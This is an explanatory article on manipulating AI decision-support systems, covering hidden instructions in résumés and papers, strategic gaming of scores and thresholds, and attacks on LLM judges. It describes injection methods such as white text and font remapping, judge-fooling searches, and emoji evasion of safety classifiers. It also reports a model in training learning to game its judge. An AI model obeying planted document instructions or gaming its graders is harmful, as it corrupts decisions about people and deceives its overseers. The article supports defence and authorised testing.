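# Adversarial manipulation of AI decision support, its detection, and authorised red-teaming

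## What AI decision support is and who can influence it

AI decision support is the use of an AI system's score, ranking, summary or recommendation to inform a decision made by a person or other software. Such systems shortlist job applicants, route support tickets, help settle refund disputes and draft reviews of scientific papers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision support systems as model-based platforms that process data to assist decision-makers, and dates their use to the 1970s, when many relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning later replaced much of the hand-written logic with training on data. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, added the ability to take in ordinary documents and return a summary or a verdict.

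The move to LLMs allowed more people to influence the result. A decision tree works on a fixed set of fields, but an LLM can take a whole document. The document's writer often has a stake in the outcome and can word it to influence the LLM's output.

### One application, from file to recruiter

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the employer's software ranks them and shows a recruiter the top ten. Products differ, so the account below combines published descriptions of them.

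The applicant controls everything in the PDF they upload. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 200,000 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ, assumes that the applicant has full control over the position, font, colour and layering of the text. Software chosen by the employer or its vendor then extracts the text from the file. The applicant does not know which program it is, but can run a common extraction tool on their own résumé to see roughly what comes out. Extraction discards the page's visual appearance, so text that is invisible on screen can still reach the model.

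Many systems next sort the text into fields such as skills, experience and education, and match those fields against the job requirements before making an overall judgement. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes research systems that split the work further into separate parsing, scoring and summarising steps. Each step passes on only part of what the applicant wrote. In the hireEZ study, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a crude command to the model probably gets lost in parsing because no field exists for it, whereas an invented skill goes straight into the skills field. They did not test this hypothesis.

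The model receives the applicant's text together with an instruction, the job description and sometimes other material from the employer. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening résumés with an open-source model on local machines, adds sample résumés, a description of the persona the model should adopt and a set of evaluation criteria. The applicant can read the job advertisement but has to guess the rest. Other applicants may also contribute to the input. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model receives ten résumés at once and returns a strict ranking, so each candidate's text appears alongside that of nine rivals.

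The system outputs a score, a rank or a label such as "strong match". *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) treats "strong match" as the result an unqualified applicant would aim for. The employer keeps the top ten of the 400 applicants, so the score an applicant needs depends on the other 399, and no single applicant knows what it is.

Finally, the recruiter opens the ten shortlisted files, perhaps with a summary from the model next to each. The visible page matters again at this stage. The recruiter may notice that a shortlisted candidate is weak, but won't notice a strong candidate who came eleventh, because nobody opens the other 390 files.

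### The decision rule

The decision rule turns an output into an action. It can be a threshold, a top-ten cut or a reviewer's sign-off, and sometimes it is a line of code. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) studies models that return no free text, including Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. For a yes/no question, Jev returns a probability, and the application takes "yes" if the probability exceeds 0.5. For a rating, Jev returns a number, and the application rounds it to the nearest level, so on a scale from 0 to 4, 2.4 becomes 2 and 2.6 becomes 3.

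A manipulation changes a decision only if it moves the model's output across the threshold for that decision. If the threshold is a probability of 0.5, moving the output from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the decision, but the much larger move from 0.10 to 0.45 does not. Similarly, if ten applicants are shortlisted, the applicant in 14th place needs to gain only four places, whereas the applicant in 200th place could gain a hundred and still not be shortlisted. Baxi and colleagues found that adding one sentence of praise to a résumé raised it by an average of about four places out of ten on one of their two models, when all the candidates were equally experienced. They did not model shortlisting, interviews or human review, so the effect on who gets hired remains unmeasured.

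*When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tests LLMs as reviewers of scientific papers and sorts the effect of each attack into five grades, from no change, through drift within the same class of verdict, to a strong reject that becomes a strong accept. The effects on the closed-source models it tested were mostly in the mildest grades. Their scores could still move a little, but rejections rarely became acceptances.

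An attacker therefore gains little from making the model worse in general. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on availability, which disrupt a service for its other users, from attacks on integrity, which make a system produce the output the attacker wants. A job applicant who wanted to manipulate a screening system would attack its integrity, which barely changes overall accuracy. If the system would otherwise get 380 of 400 decisions right and one manipulator displaces a deserving candidate from the top ten, two more decisions are wrong and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%, which would not look unusual to an employer who watches only that figure.

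### Three ways in

An outsider who wants a particular decision could also attack the model or the computers around it. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks at deployment, when a finished model processes new inputs, from attacks during training, when the attacker inserts or alters data the model learns from. They leave a third option, breaking into the platform that hosts the system, to traditional cybersecurity.

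In the hiring example, the deployment-time attacker edits their own résumé. The training-time attacker has to add false records to the scoring model's data before it is trained, and will probably affect many later candidates whose outcomes don't matter to the attacker. The intruder logs into the applicant database and changes the score. Manipulation of decision support, as a subject, mainly concerns the deployment-time attack, which requires the least access because the organisation has invited the outsider to submit material. Planting false material in a source that the system consults while running is also a deployment-time attack, because it involves no retraining.

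### Whose question is it to settle?

A definition of manipulation has to leave room for honest persuasion, such as a job applicant's case for being hired. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, bases its definition on source authority, which is the right of a source to settle a given question. It defines indirect prompt injection as external content that attempts to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. The wording of the text is a poor test, because emails and manuals contain instructions that a system ought to follow, and a plain factual claim can influence a decision without instructing anyone.

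They make this testable with three conditions:

1. The attacker controls content that the system meets during its ordinary task, and writes it from what someone in that role would know or from invention.
2. The user's request fixes the decision, or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
3. Accepting the content would produce a harmful outcome that the testers defined in advance.

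Their running example is a dispute over a damaged item. The person in charge asks the system to resolve it and to base the refund on the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer claims $1,074.99 in their evidence. A buyer can state why they want a refund, but the amount must come from the order record.

In its simplest form, honest self-promotion passes this test, because an applicant who truthfully writes that she led a team of six is answering a question the employer asked. Praise without facts is harder to classify. Baxi and colleagues treat self-promotional text as prompt injection if it adds no qualification and aims to influence the model. Wang and colleagues call a changed decision legitimate only if it traces back to a change of facts from an authorised source, so a decision that changes because of praise alone would count as manipulated, even if the praise is sincere. Under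 the Amazon conditions, the answer depends on the effect of the praise. If the employer has said that years of experience decide the ranking, the second condition holds when praise lifts a less experienced candidate over a more experienced one, but not when the praised candidate would have won anyway. The same sentence can therefore be harmless in one application and an attack in another, which makes such attacks hard to detect from the text.

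Suppose an applicant with five years of experience claims ten. The employer asked for this information, and the applicant is the source for it. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon classify such a lie as misinformation, not injection, and note that detecting it usually requires independent evidence. In their example, the task asks only for the buyer's stated reason, and the buyer falsely reports damage.

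This carve-out is reasonable, because establishing who has authority over each question can't show whether an applicant's claimed five years were really five. But the lies it excludes can move an applicant over the cut and displace a rival just as an injection would, and a system that resists every injection in a test set may still accept them as true. The boundary also depends on the employer's arrangements. If the employer names a professional register as the authority on licences, a false claim to hold a licence contradicts the designated record and therefore counts as an injection.

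In the hireEZ study, Zhang and colleagues count a hidden list of skills as data injection, meaning an injection that contains no command, even if the applicant has the skills. But applicants have the authority to state their skills. The two positions are consistent if that authority covers what an applicant tells the employer openly, but not giving the software one résumé and the recruiter another. Neither paper states this explicitly.

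A false statement of the organisation's own policy is the clearest case. The platform decides its refund policy, so a buyer cannot change it by writing that it adds repair costs to refunds, even though the message contains no command and may sound entirely cooperative. The same applies to an applicant's cover letter that falsely says the company waives its degree requirement for referred candidates. The Amazon group built its experiments around such attempts to tamper with a task already in progress.

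The authority test is weak because it depends on knowing who holds the authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Paying is correct if the approval is real but completes the attack if it is invented, and the system may be unable to tell which when it must act. Refusing all such claims would block the genuine ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prefer to judge each action by the norms of its context, including who sent the request, whom it affects and when it counts as authorised. They argue that no fixed policy can stop every false context without also stopping some legitimate requests.

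The Amazon benchmark avoids the problem by stating the authority in every request, though its paper acknowledges that cases without such a statement may still be prompt injection. Even so, the benchmark's two annotators agreed less often on the second condition (84.7% of 111 draft cases) than on the first (92.8%) or the third (98.2%). Real organisations seldom write down which source has authority on which question, so disagreement is probably greater in practice.

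### What the attacker knows

At a minimum, an attacker knows that AI is in use. Zhang and colleagues assume only this much in the hireEZ study, where the applicant knows that employers commonly screen by machine but does not know the system's design, prompt or parsing, and cannot query it.

An attacker at the next level knows what the system rewards. Much of this is public, since job advertisements list requirements and marketplaces publish their dispute rules. The attackers in the Amazon benchmark know the public structure of the environment and which decisions their material is likely to affect, but not the exact task or anyone else's records. One of them is a seller who stands to lose $2,799.99 on a camera. He knows from the marketplace's published policy that it treats objective defects differently from subjective disagreement, so he knows to argue that the buyer's measurements are merely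 subjective.

Attackers have more influence if they can query the system, because they can submit a draft, see the output and revise it to search for text that works. *JevOut* (2026) reports results for 508 decisions that Jev initially got right. One neutral sentence moved 2.2% of them to the wrong answer the attacker had picked, one sentence written with that answer in mind moved 16.9%, and a search with up to 64 queries per decision moved 61.4%. Some of the changes found by search may not be errors. When Wang and colleagues reran the attack, 99 of its 125 successes had added new facts, and a decision that changes because of new facts may be correct. Their own attack, which discards any comment that adds a fact, changed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions, with an average of about 14 queries per success. A single fixed comment naming a wrong answer changed 17.1%. Querying therefore still seems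 to help considerably under the stricter rule, though the searched comments also contained arguments and the fixed one did not.

Ordinary applicants rarely have this. They send one file and may hear nothing back, or only a rejection some weeks later. The hireEZ study found no machine-optimised text among the résumés it flagged, which is consistent with this limited access, but it looked for the garbled strings that older optimisation methods produce. A fluent sentence found by repeated querying would not stand out. An applicant can also test a résumé on a public model, but how well the results carry over to an employer's system depends on how similar the two are, which the applicant cannot check.

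All three of these attackers are at or near what NIST calls black-box, where the attacker has minimal knowledge of the system and may be able to query it. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and the model's architecture. Assuming full knowledge is unrealistic for an applicant but useful in authorised red-teaming, where testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out the worst case.

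### Two basic measures

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's predefined outcome occurs, so it depends on which outcome is chosen. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon define the outcome as a specific harmful action, such as a refund of the wrong amount. They score it separately from task completion because the system can complete its task and take the harmful action in the same run.

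The decision flip rate is the share of cases in which manipulation changes the final decision. Write $x_i$ for the honest version of case $i$, $x_i'$ for the manipulated version, and $D$ for the decision once the decision rule has been applied. Over $n$ cases,

$$\text{decision flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[D(x_i') \neq D(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree.

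The attack success rate and the flip rate can differ widely. Suppose an attacker manipulates 100 applications, none of which would have made the shortlist otherwise. If the attacker's goal is to raise the score by five points and this happens for 60 applications, the attack success rate is 60%. If 12 of those 60 make the shortlist, the flip rate at the shortlist is 12%. If the recruiter then turns down four of those 12, the flip rate for interviews is 8%.

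Some flips are noise, because models do not always give the same answer to the same query. When Wang and colleagues repeated the query with no added text, 1.4% of Jev's correct decisions changed. They therefore count a flip in their main results only if the output passes the boundary by at least a tenth of the scale. Without that margin, their flip rate would be 44.9% instead of 34.7%. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) handles the noise by running each prompt several times and comparing majority votes.

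Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single flip rate, which measures how often a model changes its answer when a user pushes back, counts corrected errors together with abandoned right answers. Counting only decisions that were correct before the manipulation excludes the corrections, but it requires knowing the correct decision. This is easy on a benchmark, whereas in hiring the correct decision is often disputed.

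## Aiming at a score, a threshold or a ranking

Strategic classification is the study of people who change the input to a classifier to get the result they want. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe this as a game with two moves. The organisation publishes its rule, and each person then decides whether to change their details, knowing how much money or effort the change will take. Their opening example is a school that favours applicants with many books at home, because the number of books predicts success at school. Parents who know this can improve their child's chances by buying an attic full of books that nobody reads.

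Write $x$ for a person's real features, $z$ for the features they submit, $f$ for the score, $\tau$ for the threshold, $b$ for the benefit of passing and $c(x,z)$ for the cost of the change. The person submits the $z$ that maximises

$$b\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(z)\ge\tau]-c(x,z)$$

where the bracket counts 1 if $z$ passes and 0 if it does not. Anyone who already passes changes nothing. Everyone else looks for the cheapest $z$ that passes, and submits it only if it costs less than $b$. Going further than the threshold would cost more and gain nothing, so gamed applications collect right at the threshold.

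The cost of manipulation can be lost revenue rather than a payment. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and defined the cost as the revenue a spammer loses by altering the message. A spammer who deletes the link to malware may get past the filter, but the message no longer leads readers to the malware.

### Raising the bar

Suppose passing is worth $b = 1$, raising a score costs 10 per unit, and the threshold is 0.70. Applicants then gain by raising their scores to the threshold if they need to add less than 0.10. Someone at 0.65 passes at a cost of 0.50, while someone at exactly 0.60 would only break even, at a cost of 1.00. The employer wanted people with a real score of at least 0.70, but nearly everyone with a real score of 0.60 or more passes.

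The obvious correction is to raise the threshold to 0.80. Only people whose true score is above 0.70 then benefit from gaming, so the same people pass as would have passed a threshold of 0.70 without gaming. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm generalises this correction by looking for the threshold that makes the fewest errors on labelled examples, after allowing for how far people would find it worthwhile to move their scores.

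The correction depends on everyone gaming and paying the same cost. The table shows five applicants, some of whom do not fit that assumption.

| Applicant | Real score | Cost per unit | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, usual cost | 0.65 | 10 | Passes, pays 0.50 | Fails (would cost 1.50) |
| Qualified, usual cost | 0.72 | 10 | Passes, pays nothing | Passes, pays 0.80 |
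| Qualified, won't game | 0.72 | n/a | Passes, pays nothing | Fails |
| Qualified, high cost | 0.72 | 20 | Passes, pays nothing | Fails (would cost 1.60) |
| Unqualified, low cost | 0.65 | 5 | Passes, pays 0.25 | Passes, pays 0.75 |

The higher threshold stops one unqualified applicant, but it also rejects two qualified ones and still admits the unqualified applicant who can raise a score easily. The qualified applicant who still passes now has to spend 0.80 to be admitted, whereas before she was admitted without spending anything.

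Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, measure this harm as social burden, the average cost qualified people would have to incur to be sure of passing. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) instead counts the effort qualified people actually make. The two measures differ for the high-cost applicant, who adds 1.60 to the social burden but makes no effort because she gives up. Effort alone is therefore a misleading measure, since it can fall when passing becomes too costly for more qualified people.

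Hardt and colleagues' guarantee also requires the cost of changing features to be what they call separable. In the simplest case, each set of features is assigned a number, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the increase in that number, or zero if it falls. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that between any two sets of features, one direction must then be free. That is plausible for a single score, which anyone can lower at no cost, but less plausible for a nurse's résumé and an electrician's, because turning either into the other takes years. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

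A ranking has no fixed threshold to raise. If only the top ten applicants are shortlisted, the score needed to get in rises as people game their scores. If all 400 applicants add 0.05 to their scores, the same ten make the shortlist and their effort gains them nothing. But an applicant who stays honest while the others game their scores will lose places, so each has a reason to join in.

### Gaming and real improvement

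Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" for methods that bring an unintended advantage without being dishonest or against the rules. The parents with the full attic own the books and can answer truthfully if the school asks how many they have. They have the authority to answer that question, so their answer is not an injection, and a filter for false or concealed content would not catch it.

The model is also too broad because it treats every change as cosmetic, measuring accuracy against the person's original features. Suppose one applicant raises their score from 0.65 to 0.72 by taking a course and another does it by rewording a résumé. The first is now qualified, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them, and a threshold of 0.80 meant to stop the second may shut out the first. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites a variant by Kleinberg and Raghavan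 in which effort can change the qualification itself.

Preparing for a test can raise a person's score with or without improving the ability being tested. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) mentions candidates who memorise solutions to common interview questions and students who cram for an exam without understanding the subject. A candidate who practises until she can solve unfamiliar problems has also prepared for the interview, but she will be better at the job. An employer can tell the two kinds of candidate apart by asking a new question, but usually not by relying on an automated score computed from a document.

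### Keeping the rule secret

If people game a rule because they know it, the employer might simply hide it. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Ghalme and colleagues add that secrecy can make the organisation's own decisions worse. They define the price of opacity as

$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f)$$

where, in their notation, $f$ is the organisation's rule and $\hat f$ is what people believe it to be. The first term is the error rate when people respond to their belief, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule.

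In the worked example, an employer with a threshold of 0.80 relies on qualified applicants to raise their scores to that level. If the applicant at 0.72 thinks the threshold is 0.75, she spends 0.30 to reach 0.75 and fails. Because applicants stop where they believe the threshold is, a small mistake in that belief can change many decisions.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with 20,222 real loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. The simulated borrowers could change six details, such as how much of their card limit they used, and inferred the rule from other people's results. Secrecy added about nine percentage points to the error rate when borrowers had seen only a few results, and still added about four after they had seen 4,096. With few results, about half of the creditworthy borrowers who would have passed under a public rule failed under the secret one.

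Secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections, because they had fewer results to learn from. Unrepresentative results could also mislead them. One borrower in the simulation would have got the loan on her true details, but the lender had refused all but one of the contacts she learned from, so she changed her details and was refused.

The borrowers' behaviour was simulated, and the labels came from Prosper's own risk scores, so the percentages may not carry over to real lending. The price of opacity can also be negative, when people's wrong guesses cancel out the organisation's errors. The result concerns an organisation that both raises its threshold to counter gaming and hides it. An organisation that hides a threshold it has never raised doesn't need qualified applicants to work out where the threshold is.

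*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies repeated decisions in which people cannot observe the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where a larger $\gamma$ gives old rules more weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is a factor of ten, though this is not a measured increase in errors.

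An organisation can reveal part of its decision rule rather than all or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* gives the example of a technology firm that might tell candidates to expect questions on lists and binary trees. This can give qualified people enough information to pass without giving unqualified people enough to do the same. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people are more cautious and change their details only if the change would succeed under every rule the organisation might be using.

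Suppose the employer keeps the real threshold at 0.70 but announces only that it lies between 0.70 and 0.80. A cautious applicant at 0.65 would want to reach 0.80 to be sure of passing, but that costs too much, so he doesn't try and fails. The qualified applicant who won't game still passes at 0.72. This works better than a public threshold of 0.80, but only if applicants are cautious. An applicant at 0.65 who is willing to gamble can reach 0.70 at a cost of 0.50 and pass, while a cautious one at 0.72 may spend 0.80 raising a score that already passes. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's own model, uncertainty about the threshold alone has only a limited effect. They see more potential in uncertainty about which qualities will count, and conclude that an intermediate amount generally works best.

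### When rewriting costs nothing

LLMs make scores easier to game and secrecy about the scoring less protective. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, model applicants who know neither the scoring method nor the threshold. They don't need to know either, because asking an LLM to improve a résumé takes almost no money or effort and usually helps.

The model divides a résumé into fundamental features, such as years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary and grammar. An LLM leaves the fundamental features unchanged and replaces the style features with a random draw that depends only on the LLM. Applicants then submit whichever version scores higher. Even though no applicant lies, those with a better LLM pass at least as often as equally qualified applicants with a worse one. In a trial with 100 résumés, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3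 raised the scores of unqualified applicants for a product manager job until those scores were indistinguishable from the scores of qualified applicants who had not used an LLM.

The proposed remedy is for the employer to run its own LLM over every submitted résumé, score both versions and keep the higher score. Each applicant thus gets two tickets. Take a résumé that would fail unedited, and suppose a strong LLM gives it a 60% chance of passing and a weak one 20%. If the employer's LLM independently gives it a 50% chance, the probabilities become

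$$1-0.4\times0.5=0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.8\times0.5=0.6$$

so the gap between the two applicants shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

The guarantee assumes that the best threshold stays the same after the employer adds the second ticket. Cohen and colleagues show that this holds if the employer's LLM is no better than the one the advantaged applicants use. They also prove that many repeated tickets remove the gap entirely, but that result requires the employer's LLM to be at least as good as the advantaged applicants'. An employer that doesn't know which LLMs applicants use can't easily tell which condition it meets.

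A test of the scheme used 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers, and an open-source scorer that compares words in the résumé with words in the job description. Half of the applicants had access to GPT-4o and the others had no LLM. For the design job, the share of qualified applicants who passed rose from 22% to 38%, and the gap between the groups fell from 27 percentage points to 1. For the project manager job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the group without an LLM was given GPT-4o-mini, the gap was already small and the scheme did not clearly reduce it.

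The screen was still poor. Its overall accuracy for the project manager job rose from 54.8% to 56.3%, while a coin toss would have scored 50% because half the people in the sample were qualified. The second ticket made access fairer, but it couldn't add information about ability that the scorer had never measured.

### The smallest change that crosses a threshold

An attacker may want a small change for a different reason, which is to avoid notice. The problem is then to find the smallest $\delta$ that satisfies

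$$f(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

For a linear score, where each feature has a fixed weight, the smallest change that reaches the threshold has length $(\tau-f(x))/\lVert w\rVert$, where $w$ is the list of weights. With two features weighted 0.3 and 0.4, $\lVert w\rVert$ is 0.5, so an applicant who is 0.08 short needs a total change of 0.16, made by adding 0.096 to the first feature and 0.128 to the second. An applicant whose effort grows with the length of the change would choose the same one, because the shortest change that reaches the threshold also takes the least effort.

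Inputs with many features are especially vulnerable. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $10{,}000\times0.001\times0.01=0.1$, enough to go from 0.62 to 0.72, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Deep networks are not linear, but over small distances many are close enough to linear for the method to work.

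Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that health insurance was a likely place for adversarial examples to move from theory to practice, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A clinic that submits a scan in support of a claim controls the input and profits if the claim passes. If the insurer's software approves treatment at a score of 0.70 and the scan scores 0.62, the change just calculated would be worth money to the clinic. Finlayson and colleagues also thought technical defences alone would not be enough, given the industry's mix of vested interests and process controls.

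When the article appeared, adversarial examples had had little impact outside research. The article was a forecast, so it is not evidence that this kind of billing fraud happens. The hireEZ study found no machine-optimised text among the résumés it flagged, which suggests that people use cruder methods when those are available. A clinic prepared to commit fraud can also misstate the diagnosis, which requires no knowledge of the model.

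Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a small change to a document means changing a few characters or words. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 papers on LLMs that grade other material, describes an attack by Wei and colleagues that inserts emojis into words. The emojis break up the chunks of text that a model processes, so it may no longer recognise a harmful word. Across ten models that check content for safety, including Llama Guard, GPT-4 and Claude, the attack cut detection of unsafe content by an average of 12%. In one test, detection by ShieldLM, another of the ten, fell from 71.9% to 3.5%.

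### Attacks on what happens after the prediction

A prediction often goes into an optimiser, which is software that chooses the best action given the predicted values. An attacker who cares about the action has no reason to maximise the prediction error. If $\hat y'$ is the manipulated prediction, $y$ the true values, $a(\cdot)$ the action the optimiser picks and $C$ its true cost, the damage is

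$$C(a(\hat y'),y)-C(a(y),y)$$

Suppose software reads suppliers' documents, predicts what each would really cost the buyer per unit, and gives an order of 1,000 units to the supplier with the lowest prediction. The correct figures are $10.00 for supplier A, $10.40 for B and $14.00 for C. If C manipulates its documents until its prediction drops to $11.00, the error is $3.00, but A still wins the order and the buyer loses nothing. If B instead gets its prediction down to $9.95, the error is only $0.45, but B wins the order and the buyer pays $400 more than it would have paid A. A buyer who monitored average prediction error would therefore treat C's manipulation as more serious than B's.

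Training AI models can have the same structure, because developers often train one model on the verdicts of another, the judge. The training algorithm is then the optimiser. Al Masoud and colleagues describe work by Ding and colleagues, who changed only the judge's rubric, its written grading criteria. The judge, Qwen3-14B, still agreed with the reference about 85% of the time on the benchmark used to check the rubric. On the material the attackers were targeting, its accuracy fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, and models trained on its verdicts picked up the bias. The attack requires access to the rubric, so an outsider who only submits documents couldn't carry it out.

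### Searching for text that an AI judge rewards

An attacker who can query an LLM judge does not need its weights to search for text that works. Detailed scores help this search a great deal. If three variants score 61, 63 and 62, the attacker knows which to keep, but would learn very little from seeing only "reject" for all three. Showing outsiders only the verdict therefore slows the search, although it gives honest applicants less feedback.

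Someone who can't query the judge can search on a substitute, such as the public résumé scorer that Cohen and colleagues used, and hope that the text transfers. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues covers both approaches:

- Raina and colleagues used a small open model, FlanT5, to search word by word for short phrases that raise the score of any text they follow.
- Shi and colleagues' JudgeDeceiver uses an open model's gradients, which show how the output responds to each part of the input. It optimises for the attacker's preferred verdict, for success wherever the text appears in the list of candidates, and for natural wording that is harder to detect.
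- Maloyan and Namiot used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best texts from each round.
- Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks, including PAIR, in which one LLM keeps rewriting the text in response to the judge's output.

| Attack | Judge model | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases found on FlanT5 | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 | Up to about 70% |
| JudgeDeceiver | Four open models | 89% to 99% on average |
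| JudgeDeceiver, optimised on Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% |
| JudgeDeceiver, optimised on Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 79% |
| Genetic search | Gemma 3 4B | 73.8% |
| PAIR | Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% |
| PAIR | GPT-4o | About 70% |

The rates can't be compared across rows because the tasks and the definitions of success differ. In some experiments the judge had to pick the attacker's answer over competing answers, and in others it only had to give a higher score. Some of the texts are open commands to the judge, and manually written versions of those work less well. The best manual baseline for JudgeDeceiver reached about 40%.

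An attack's success also depends on which text the attacker can change. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks on the judge's own prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often, on average, than attacks inside the submitted text, the only part an applicant controls. Their attacks succeeded in 50% to 68% of cases against open models and in 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

How easily a judge can be fooled also depends on the format of the judgement. Raina and colleagues found that judges scoring one text at a time were easier to fool than judges comparing two, because in a comparison the same phrase has to work in both positions. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt template alone could shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, a committee of seven different models reduced attack success rates to between 10% and 19%, presumably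 because a text tuned to one judge has to work on several.

Commercial defences can fail against combined attacks. Conventional attacks did not work on Alibaba's PAI-Judge, but Li and colleagues raised average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.0 by adding a long irrelevant ending to PAIR-optimised text.

None of these results concerns a closed model released in 2026, so the rates may not hold for current judges. More capable judges do not necessarily resist manipulation better. Zhao and colleagues tested judges that check answers to reasoning problems by submitting only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as the answer. In the worst cases the judges, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4, accepted these empty answers 80% to 90% of the time. Larger models often did worse, apparently because they solved the problem themselves instead of checking the submitted answer.

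This last failure can happen without a human attacker. A model in training also submits answers, receives scores and adjusts, so training is a query-based search. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained against such a judge learned the trick on its own and ended up producing little more than opening phrases.

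## Hidden instructions in submitted documents

Hiding an instruction in a document is simpler than many of the attacks on LLM judges described above because it doesn't require a search for text that works. A job applicant, for example, can write a sentence addressed to the employer's model in white text on a white page and upload the file. People have done this with résumés, scientific papers and court filings. The best count of how often they try it comes from hiring, while most tests of whether it works use scientific papers.

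### How invisible text reaches the model

A PDF stores text as character codes, together with the font, size, colour and position in which to draw them. A person sees the drawn page, but extraction software usually reads the codes, which are the same for a white letter as for a black one. In the hireEZ study, Zhang and colleagues list four ways to exploit this. With an ordinary PDF editor, an applicant can match the text to the background colour, shrink it to about one point, place it outside the visible page or behind another element, or put it in a layer that viewers don't display.

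In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid instructions more subtly, by altering a font. Every font contains a table linking each character code to a shape. They changed this table so that the codes for an instruction displayed as harmless text, such as a copyright notice. A reader sees normal text with no suspicious gap on the page, but software that copies the codes gets the instruction.

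Whether hidden text reaches the AI model depends on the software that reads the file. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, placed white text and tiny text above a paper's title and checked what several tools extracted. ChatGPT's web service, the extraction library PyMuPDF and Mistral's document reader all extracted both kinds of text from the PDF. Google's Gemini web service extracted neither, and neither did Mistral's reader when given an image of the page. An image contains only what the viewer draws, so white text on a white background leaves nothing to recognise, and text in a font altered to display a copyright notice should be read only as that notice. Reading documents as images therefore blocks the simplest versions of the attack, though software may still detect pale text that a person would overlook.

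### Why a model may obey it

The model receives its task and the submitted document as one sequence of text. The employer intends the task as an instruction and the document as material to assess, but nothing in the sequence forces the model to treat them differently. Developers train models to follow instructions, and an instruction inside a résumé looks much like one from the employer. Hiding the text keeps people from noticing it but doesn't make the model more likely to follow it.

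The weakness became widely known in March 2023, when, according to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot generate false information. The same paper reports that injected instructions work better inside markers that imitate the model's chat format. This fits the explanation above, since such markers are among the few cues a model has about which text came from its user.

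Keuper noticed that the most easily manipulated models were also the ones that filled in the review form correctly. DeepSeek-R1 70B, by contrast, gave ratings that don't exist on the form in 70% of its reviews, and its acceptance rate stayed at 5% or 6% whatever the injected text. Keuper speculates that following instructions precisely makes a model more vulnerable. This can't be a general rule, because a model can evidently follow its user closely and still ignore commands in the document. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, rarely raised its scores in response to a hidden instruction.

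### Hidden text in résumés

Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ in two datasets. The first, from a product that matches applicants to jobs, contains 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025. The second contains 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025, taken from several applicant tracking systems, which employers use to manage applications. Their detector flagged hidden injections in 993 résumés in the first dataset (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%), or about 1% overall.

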